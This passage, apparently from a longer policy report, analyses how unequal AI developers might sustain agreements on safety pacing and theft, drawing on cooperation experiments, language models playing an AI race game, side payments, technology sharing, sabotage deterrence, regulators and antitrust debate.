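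Talking seems to help unequal players cooperate. In Murnighan and King's experiments, players often found ways to take turns that raised the weaker player's earnings when they could exchange messages, but rarely cooperated when they couldn't. AI developers can negotiate, so inequality would probably cause them less trouble than it caused the silent pairs in Bonn.

### When inequality helps

*Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2019) models people who repeatedly choose how much to put into a common pot. Players may differ in how much they can give and in how productive their contributions are. Extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but if some players are more productive than others, some inequality in how much they can give can make cooperation easier.

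To see why, suppose that two players share the pot equally. Each 10 units from the more productive player become 18, and each 10 from the other become 14. The players either contribute everything or nothing, and stop for good if the other does:

| More productive player has | Other player has | Critical discount factor, more productive player | Critical discount factor, other player |
|---|---|---|---|
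| 10 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10 | None below 1 | 0.03 |

When both players have equal means, the less productive one is more tempted to stop contributing, since it gives up 3 by contributing and gets 9 from its partner. Doubling the productive player's means doubles that 9, so the other player has more to lose. But if the productive player has 100, it gives up 10 by contributing and gets only 7 from its partner, so it would rather have no agreement. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, groups did best when the more productive people also had more to contribute, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive people had more.

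An AI leader often has both better methods and more chips. This resembles the second row, or the fourth if the gap is very large. The comparison works only if each developer benefits from what the other contributes, as both would from shared safety research.

Unequal fallback options have less predictable effects. Wilson and Wu let people leave a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and varied what they would get by leaving. When both players would get the same amount, its size hardly changed how often they cooperated. When the amounts were unequal, the results could be either very efficient or very inefficient.

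People also respond to how much they could gain by defecting. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had people play eight games in which one player moved first. The games varied in how much the second player would gain by defecting against a cooperative partner, and how much the partner would lose. Few second players returned cooperation in all eight games, and most changed their strategy as the payoffs changed. This fits the earlier warning that a leader's record of cooperation is poor evidence of what it will do once it has more to gain by defecting.

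### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested behaviour in a race directly. They paired people recruited online, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

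Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A loser faced no such risk.

Under these rules, even a cautious player has an incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even at the highest risk level, the player's chance of a setback is only 10 per cent. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. In real races, such a small lead seldom wins everything.

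Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but after the first round, both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time (p = 0.84). They also expected people who took more risks in an earlier gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but risk-taking in that task did not predict their choices.

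The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than either of the other groups. But this group played in a later wave, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. The differences between the risk levels are no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

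People reacted to risk much less than a calculating player would. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy successful strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which used the same game, reports that the model's main version predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest. The model fits the human data better when success has very little influence on which strategies spread.

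### Did falling behind make people reckless?

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Their main findings concern a rival's last choice and a player's position in the race. The table shows how each was associated with choosing Unsafe in the next round. A positive number means that Unsafe was more likely:

| Analysis | Rival's last choice was Unsafe | Each extra step ahead |
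|---|---|---|
| Full regression, adjusting for the player's first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Full regression, without that adjustment | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Simpler regression, adjusting for the first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Simpler regression, without that adjustment | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p between 0.05 and 0.1) |
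| Preregistered model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The full regressions and the preregistered model allow the effects to vary with both players' previous choices. The figures for position apply when both players had chosen Safe, and the figures for the rival's choice apply when the player had chosen Safe and the gap was average. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after seeing a rival choose it.

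The response to the rival is the stronger result, but it is less than half as large in the preregistered model, which accounts for each pair's general level of recklessness. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that were reckless throughout.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weak. In the full regression, position is barely significant with the adjustment for the first choice and not significant without it. In the simpler regressions, the effect of position has the opposite sign. The effect also depends on the player's own last move. If we combine the coefficients from the first row's regression, each step ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent after both players chose Safe, but raises them by about 23 per cent after both chose Unsafe.

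The signs are confusing partly because Unsafe choices create leads. Pham and colleagues report that the winners in this experiment chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than the losers. A player who is ahead may have got there by taking risks, and may keep taking them. Researchers could separate the effect of being ahead from this tendency to take risks by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

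The rules also give followers more reason to choose Unsafe. A player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe gains 1.4 at no risk. For a player who is certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the same choice gains 1.4 but adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing a prize of 100. Followers who understood this would choose Unsafe even if they weren't afraid, so it is surprising that position didn't matter more.

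In a real AI race, a catastrophe would hurt the follower too, but Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied only private risk. They also warn that these patterns come from exploratory analysis and do not show that one round's choice caused the next.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe choices was:

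| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but for different reasons. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of a person's next choice, accounting for 48 per cent of a statistical model's predictive weight, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in this respect, at 51 per cent, though it chose Unsafe much less often. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

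Being behind affected the models differently. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, copies in last place chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time and leaders 20 per cent. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, leaders chose Unsafe more often than copies in last place, 63 per cent of the time against 50. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices. As with people, some of these leaders may have been ahead because they had chosen Unsafe earlier.

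The description of the executive affected the models' choices far more than their position in the race did. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to gamble had almost no correlation with their choices in the race, so a prompt of this kind works more like an order than like a personality.

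Some models may also lose track of the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent. They did not report this test for the seven models in the table, so we can't tell how well those models followed the race.

### Do models respond to temptation?

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) varied the temptation to defect in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received 10 for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. The temptation gain is x and the critical discount factor is x/10, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain as x rises from 0 to 10. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible result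 of the previous round.

GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose, and came close to always defecting at the highest values. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less forgiving. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy for every x below 10. Neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor Llama 3.3 changed its behaviour when the game became more likely to end after each round, although a game that may end sooner makes future punishment less of a threat. Pham and colleagues mention another 2026 study in which models' cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. None of these results test inequality, because both players in Pal and colleagues' game always had the same payoffs.

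A one-sentence instruction could outweigh the incentives. All five models almost always defected when told to exploit the other player as much as possible, and four did when told to get more points than the other player. If a developer asked a model for advice on keeping an agreement, the answer might depend more on how the question was phrased than on what was in the developer's interest.

Repetition helped language models cooperate in CoopEval, a set of experiments described in Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. Six models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games. On a scale where 0 is everyone defecting and 1 is full cooperation, they averaged 0.07 without any aid to cooperation, 0.59 when they met the same partner repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could agree to contracts that transferred payoffs depending on what each did. Developers without an outside enforcer would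 have to rely on repetition, unless they found a way to make such payments binding.

Tewolde also simulated what would happen if the more successful models became more common. Average cooperation rose to 0.99 with repeated play. Without it, the average fell to 0.02 because the only model that sometimes cooperated died out.

### The leader's temptation or the follower's fear?

None of these experiments tests a leader whose T rises while its other payoffs and the follower's stay the same. Beckenkamp and colleagues raised the better-paid player's other positive payoffs along with T, and the two people in the AI race had identical payoffs throughout. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a leader would respond to a breakthrough.

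The experiments give more reason to worry about the follower than the leader. In the Bonn experiment, the worse-paid player was more likely to end a period of cooperation, even though cooperating required the same patience from both players. This looks more like resentment than fear, since either player risked getting 0 by cooperating. Resentment might also lead a follower to reject terms that leave it permanently behind, as many Japanese officers rejected the naval ratio.

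Companies might tolerate unequal terms better than students. The students earned about €12 each and could afford to give up a little money to avoid being outdone. A company that did the same could lose billions, and its investors might object. But founders can care a lot about who wins, and a few have enough control over their companies to act on it.

In the race, people responded more clearly to a rival's last move than to their own position. If developers behave in a similar way, one breach could set off others, whether the developer that commits it is ahead or behind. Developers are more likely to retaliate by mistake, because they can't see every choice a rival makes, as people in the experiment could.

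The leader's temptation is harder to study because it depends on the size of the prize. The online players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and no experimenter can offer anything like control of the market for advanced AI. If better-off players resist a small temptation in a laboratory, that is weak evidence that a real leader would resist a large one.

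## What can keep an agreement stable when one side is more tempted?

At a discount factor of 0.7, the leader from the earlier example, with a T of 9, an R of 3 and a P of 1, gains 1.33 more by defecting than by keeping the peace, while the follower, whose T is 5, gains 2.67 more by keeping the peace. A side payment closes the leader's gap by raising its R. Joining the two norms into one agreement increases what each party loses if cooperation collapses. A threat of sabotage or a fine from an outside enforcer lowers the leader's T.

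### Paying the leader to comply

Suppose the follower pays the leader x at the end of each period, after seeing that the leader has complied. The leader keeps the peace if

(3 + x) / 0.3 ≥ 9 + 0.7 / 0.3

This simplifies to 3 + x ≥ 3.4, so x must be at least 0.4. The follower must also prefer paying for peace to defecting:

(3 − x) / 0.3 ≥ 5 + 0.7 / 0.3

This simplifies to 3 − x ≥ 2.2, so x can be at most 0.8. Any payment from 0.4 to 0.8 keeps both developers in the agreement.

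The follower might wait for the leader to comply and then refuse to pay. If the payment is 0.8, refusing would save the follower 0.8 today but lose it 1.2 in every later period. Those later losses are worth 2.8 today, so the follower does better by paying. If it paid at the start of each period instead, a leader that planned to defect could take the money first, and the smallest payment that keeps the leader complying would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57.

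These payments are small because the leader would lose all the later ones if it defected. In a single-round game, the follower would have to offer at least 6, the leader's full gain from defecting.

With side payments, whether an agreement can hold depends on the pair's combined gains and losses. The two temptation gains add up to 8 and the two losses from a collapse add up to 4 per period, so some payment will work if the discount factor is at least 8/(8 + 4), or about 0.67. Without payments, the discount factor must be at least 0.75. But the follower can afford only so much. At a discount factor of 0.7, each rise of 1 in the leader's T adds 0.3 to the payment the leader needs, and once T passes about 10.3, no payment satisfies both sides.

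Experiments suggest that people use such payments when they can. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) let players in unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas promise to pay each other for cooperating, and cooperation became much more common. But those promises were binding, and even then mutual defection remained an equilibrium of the game that followed.

Unequal patience affects who should pay. *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Fong and Surti, 2009) finds that when both players are patient enough, the best outcomes involve full cooperation and repeated payments from the impatient player to the patient one. That suits a rich, patient leader, which would receive the payments. A leader that is both more tempted and less patient needs to receive money, but the most efficient arrangement might require it to pay. The paper also finds that full cooperation isn't always best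 for the players, even when it produces the largest combined payoff in each round.

The follower could give the leader shares instead of cash. If the leader owned 12 per cent of the follower, racing alone would damage its investment. The leader's T would fall to 8.52, its R would rise to 3.36 and its P to 1.12, which gives a critical discount factor just below 0.7. The follower's other owners would get 88 per cent of every payoff, so the follower's critical discount factor would stay at 0.5. This works only if the leader can't sell the shares before it defects. Large holdings in AI developers already exist. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent.

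A follower might still refuse to finance the company it is trying to catch. The leader could spend the money on chips, which would raise its P and make the threat of a race less effective. Compensating the leader with something that doesn't help it race would avoid this, but the leader might value that less.

### Sharing technology with the follower

Benefits can also flow from the leader to the follower. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower gives up the race. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

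In the model, two states choose in each period whether to do research. Every discovery brings a modest benefit and has a small chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share or the follower does any research, both race from then on. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes.

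Paying the follower to stay out of the race can fail, because the gap grows if the follower stops its research and receives only money. In the terms used here, the growing gap raises the leader's P. A race becomes less of a threat to the leader, so the most it is willing to pay keeps falling, and in some cases it eventually stops paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing while it still has a chance, which ends the deal. Sharing technology prevents this because the follower remains able to race.

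Stafford and Trager find that technology can sometimes keep an agreement stable when money can't. This is most likely when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. In some other cases, only money works.

The size of the gap matters too. In one of the paper's examples, the deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. When the two are nearly equal, at a gap of one, the follower would rather try to win. At three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. Higher stakes can help, because a leader that would suffer badly from losing has more reason to keep a close follower out of the race. If the harm from losing were 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would refuse to share at any gap.

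Some deals survive even when one side can't monitor the other at all. If the leader can't see the follower's research, the follower may still keep to the deal, because secret research could cause an accident that exposes it, and the small chance of overtaking the leader might not seem worth the expense. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share on a fixed schedule. This arrangement is fragile because a leader that has made no discoveries for several periods may have nothing left to share, and the follower can't tell bad luck from cheating.

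One objection to sharing is that it strengthens a rival. The nuclear record gives some support to both this objection and the case for sharing. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that their draft treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the final 1968 treaty promised them access to civilian technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. But studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. One of those studies also finds that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

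The objection is stronger for AI because last year's model may differ from this year's only in degree, whereas a civilian reactor and a bomb are different things. The follower can also build directly on what it receives. The leader could let the follower use its models over the internet without revealing how they work, but the follower would then learn less about building its own, so the gap could grow as it does under cash payments.

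The deal also restrains only the follower. The leader can still move towards transformative AI as fast as it likes, so slowing development of the most advanced systems would require a separate limit on the leader's pace. Technology sharing would still make theft less tempting, because a follower that regularly received older models would gain less by stealing the newest.

### Joining the two norms

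The leader is usually more tempted to break the pacing norm, and the follower to break the norm against theft. That difference helps keep the agreement stable if they treat the two norms as a package, so that breaking either ends cooperation on both.

The idea of linking markets comes from *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), which studied firms that compete in several markets. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) explains the result with two identical firms in two markets. In the first market, the firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep prices high. In the second, where they set prices half as often, they need about 0.71. If cheating in either market starts a price war in both, they need only about 0.62 to collude in both. At that level, the threat of a price war in the first market is more than enough to prevent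 cheating there, and linking the markets lets the excess help prevent cheating in the second.

Suppose the developers have a discount factor of 0.6, so that losing 1 in every later period is equivalent to losing 1.5 today. The leader would gain 4 by breaking the safety norm and then lose 2 per period, while the follower would gain 1 and then lose 2 per period. If the leader broke the norm against theft, it would gain 0.5 and then lose 3 per period. The follower would gain 4.5 from theft and then lose 2 per period, because the leader would respond by withdrawing something the follower values, such as access to its models.

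| | Leader's gain | Leader's loss, in today's value | Follower's gain | Follower's loss, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Theft alone | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Both together | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

If the two norms were separate agreements, both would fail, because the leader would break the safety norm and the follower would steal. The joined agreement holds. A party that breaks one norm expects to lose both, so it might as well break both, but even then it would lose more than it gained. The leader would gain 4.5 and lose 7.5, and the follower would gain 5.5 and lose 6.

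Linking the norms works here because each party has little to gain from breaking the norm that tempts the other. If the leader were the more tempted party on both, linking them would only combine two norms that fail. According to Thomas, Bernheim and Whinston also found that linking identical markets makes no difference when firms can observe everything.

The follower in the example has only 0.5 to spare. If a wider capability gap raised its gain from theft above 5, the whole agreement would fail. The leader has 3 to spare, so it could pay the follower up to 1.2 per period, which would keep the follower in the agreement until its gain from theft reached 8. Side payments and linkage therefore work well together.

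The example assumes that the two losses add up. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage creates extra enforcement power when the issues are substitutes, meaning each matters more to a party that has lost the other. It has the opposite effect when they are complements. The two norms might be substitutes for the leader and complements for the follower. For the leader, theft is worse during a race, when its newest weights are most valuable, so losing both norms could hurt more than the sum of the separate losses. The follower might mind a race less if it could steal the leader's results. If losing both norms reduced its payoff by less than about 3.7 per period, instead of 4, the follower would defect.

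An agreement that joins two norms may also need weaker terms on one of them. Limão finds in *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies* that when two policies are independent, linking them weakens cooperation on the one that was easier to enforce and strengthens it on the other. Negotiators who wanted a strict rule against theft might have to accept looser limits on pace, or the reverse.

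The greatest drawback is that a breakdown spreads. Thomas considers two markets that each have a one in four chance of a slump that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation has a 56 per cent chance of surviving in both, a 38 per cent chance of surviving in only one and a 6 per cent chance of surviving in neither. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance of total collapse rises from 6 to 44 per cent. For AI developers, a suspected theft could restart a race even if everybody had kept to the agreed pace.

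Theft is easy to suspect but hard to detect. In the example, a follower that only stole would gain 4.5 and, if caught, lose 6, so the leader must catch at least three thefts in four to deter it. If the leader caught only half, the follower would steal despite the linkage.

A gentler rule might help. Thomas finds that firms in noisy markets can do better if they respond mildly to trouble in one market and harshly to trouble in both. This fails if there is too little noise, because a firm can then cheat in one market, blame bad luck and count on the other market showing no trouble. Thomas also shows that linking a perfectly observed market to a noisy one may add nothing, and that very frequent false alarms can make it better to keep the two markets separate. Pacing could resemble the perfectly observed market if inspectors can check the chips, while theft is likely to stay noisy. Developers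 might therefore reserve the joint punishment for thefts with strong evidence.

### Threatening to sabotage a breach

The remedies discussed so far take effect after a breach, which is too late if a leader might win outright before its rival can respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead describes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

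The threat of sabotage lowers the leader's expected T. In the example with a discount factor of 0.7, a one in six chance of sabotage that cuts a defecting leader's payoff in that period from 9 to 1 is enough to keep the agreement stable. The threat can also deter a leader that hopes to win outright. In an earlier example, a leader with a discount factor of 0.8 would race if its chance of winning a decisive prize was above about 21 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent, rivals need about a 29 per cent chance of stopping the project to bring it down to 21 per cent.

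Methods of sabotage range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that advanced AI projects are vulnerable to all of these because they depend on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and most have lax security. They would use the threat of sabotage mainly to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* cites past cases of states sabotaging rivals' weapons programmes, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

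Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that such a threat would deter a determined rival. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, their argument is that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one that suffers an attack, so it might as well try. In the example, they would be right if sabotage merely returned the leader to the peace it had before. The leader would then lose nothing by trying, and it would race as long as it had any chance of success. Sabotage deters only if it leaves the leader worse off than compliance would have, for instance because it destroys expensive equipment or the peace collapses as well.

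Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that isn't deterred. It would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down, and rivals could respond with increasingly severe measures. But harsher measures also raise the risk of war, so a follower may be reluctant to use them. The threat is most believable when the follower thinks its survival is at stake. A leader that exceeded a pace limit by a few months might reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb its data centres.

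AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A follower might miss a real breakthrough, or attack a leader that had complied. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of a race to superintelligence with or without their proposal.

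That reply is only partly convincing. States might consider sabotage anyway, but a public doctrine that treats it as legitimate could make them quicker to act on weak evidence. The proposal includes measures meant to reduce this risk: inspections, talks about what would provoke an attack, and a graduated set of responses that starts with mild ones.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart, and they doubt that a victim could reliably retaliate or identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that autonomous research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that a threat to stop a project in advance requires neither retaliation nor an identifiable attacker. That distinguishes the threat from the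 trigger strategies discussed earlier, but it also makes mistaken attacks harder to discourage, because a state that can strike anonymously has less to fear from hitting the wrong target.

Sabotage can deter even when the two sides are unequal in power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. A much weaker follower could meet that standard, but it might fall short as the gap grows if the leader uses its better AI to strengthen its defences. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

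Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the danger of falling behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a follower could withstand a rival's breakthrough, the leader would gain less from achieving one, and the follower would have less reason to attack first. But building resilience is in tension with MAIM, under which states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a major escalation.

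Sabotage poses a further problem under the two norms discussed here, because an intruder who can disable a training run can often also copy the weights. A leader that found a rival's software in its network couldn't easily tell whether the rival was preparing to punish a breach or to commit one.

MAIM is also a proposal for states. A company that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime, so a developer that is behind could use sabotage only through a government willing to act for it. A government might do this when one developer is American and the other Chinese, but it is unlikely to when both are American.

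### Bringing in an outside enforcer

A regulator can lower T without sabotage by fining breaches. The leader's shortfall is 1.33, so an expected fine of 1.33 would keep it in the agreement. If auditors catch half of all breaches, the fine itself has to be about 2.67. Without the follower's threat to race, the expected fine would have to be 6. A fairly weak regulator may therefore be enough if the developers' own threats provide most of the deterrence.

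Such an agreement is no longer purely self-enforcing, because it depends on the regulator continuing to do its job. If everyone knew that the law would expire on a certain date and that the leader would then race, an expected fine of 1.33 would fail from the start, by backward induction.

Auditors who only report what they find are a milder form of outside help. They shorten the time it takes to detect a violation, but the other developers still have to punish it.

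A treaty between governments would also have to be self-enforcing. The American and Chinese governments could each compel their own developers to comply, but nobody could compel the governments, so each would have to prefer keeping the treaty to breaking it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a route towards enforceable treaties. Stafford and Trager suggest an international body, like the IAEA, that would share technology with states that accepted limits and could withhold it from states that broke their promises. This would give the body some power over followers but much less over a leader.

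### Competition law

The law may punish companies for making an agreement rather than for breaking it. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions give only partial protection.

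Legal risk lowers R. At a discount factor of 0.8, the leader in the example needs an R of at least 2.6 to keep the peace. If its R is 3, expected legal costs above 0.4 per period would break an agreement that would otherwise hold. The follower could bear up to 1.2, so the more tempted party again gives way first. Side payments might increase the legal risk, since paying a competitor to hold back would probably look more like a cartel than agreeing on a safety test would.

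In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal view, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that they wanted protection from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver.

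The objection has some merit. A cartel would also describe its restraint as responsible, and a pacing agreement that kept smaller firms out could raise its members' profits whether or not it reduced any danger. Higher profits from keeping the agreement worry competition authorities, but they also raise R, which can make the peace more stable.

Other officials thought an exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. But that statement covers technical information,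 and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates.

OpenAI said it needed no waiver for the safety talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broad slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The article also describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Sharing this information would help developers detect theft, but the proposal as described wouldn't permit them to agree on a pace of development. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, companies had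 asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

How developers word an agreement could affect their antitrust risk. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic, in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thought the companies would have done better to emphasize joint safety protocols and present slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. No court ruling on AI pacing appears in this debate, so a developer has to decide how much legal risk to take before it knows who is right.

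According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better than the law required after they had worked together on cleaner engines. The case suggests that AI developers would be safer treating a shared safety norm as a minimum that any of them may exceed.

Developers could also each decide to wait without an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That would reduce the legal risk, but they would have to guess each other's terms, and firms that collude without talking have usually been fairly equal. If competition law prevents unequal developers from negotiating, parity becomes more important.

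## What have AI developers done so far?

By early December 2026, no group of AI developers had announced a joint limit on the pace of development. Several had made individual promises, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed down. But without an outside enforcer, a promise can help keep the peace only if rivals can tell when a developer breaks it and would respond in a way that leaves the offender worse off.

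### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Only OpenAI made this promise, and it would also decide whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI kept competing, but they couldn't prove that it should have stopped. The clause required nothing of the rival. A follower that kept this promise would lose its best means of punishing the leader for later skimping on safety, unlike the follower in Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing deal.

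OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded project. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was to share the technology so broadly that nobody held the ring. Sharing it that broadly could stop one company from dominating, but each additional frontier developer is another party that would have to keep a pacing agreement.

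Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. This clause is closer to a trigger strategy, because one developer's breach could lead another to relax its standards. OpenAI would notice a public release immediately, but might have trouble judging the system's safeguards.

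The clause is a weak threat. OpenAI reserved the right to respond but did not promise to, and a rival that had released an unsafe system might not lose much if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards too. The clause also does not cover anything a rival does before release.

Anthropic once pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and tied pausing to having a significant lead. If Anthropic were twelve months ahead and considered six months significant, it could pause for six months while its rival kept going, then be free to resume with the rival still six months behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, the leader would instead wait for its rival to catch up.

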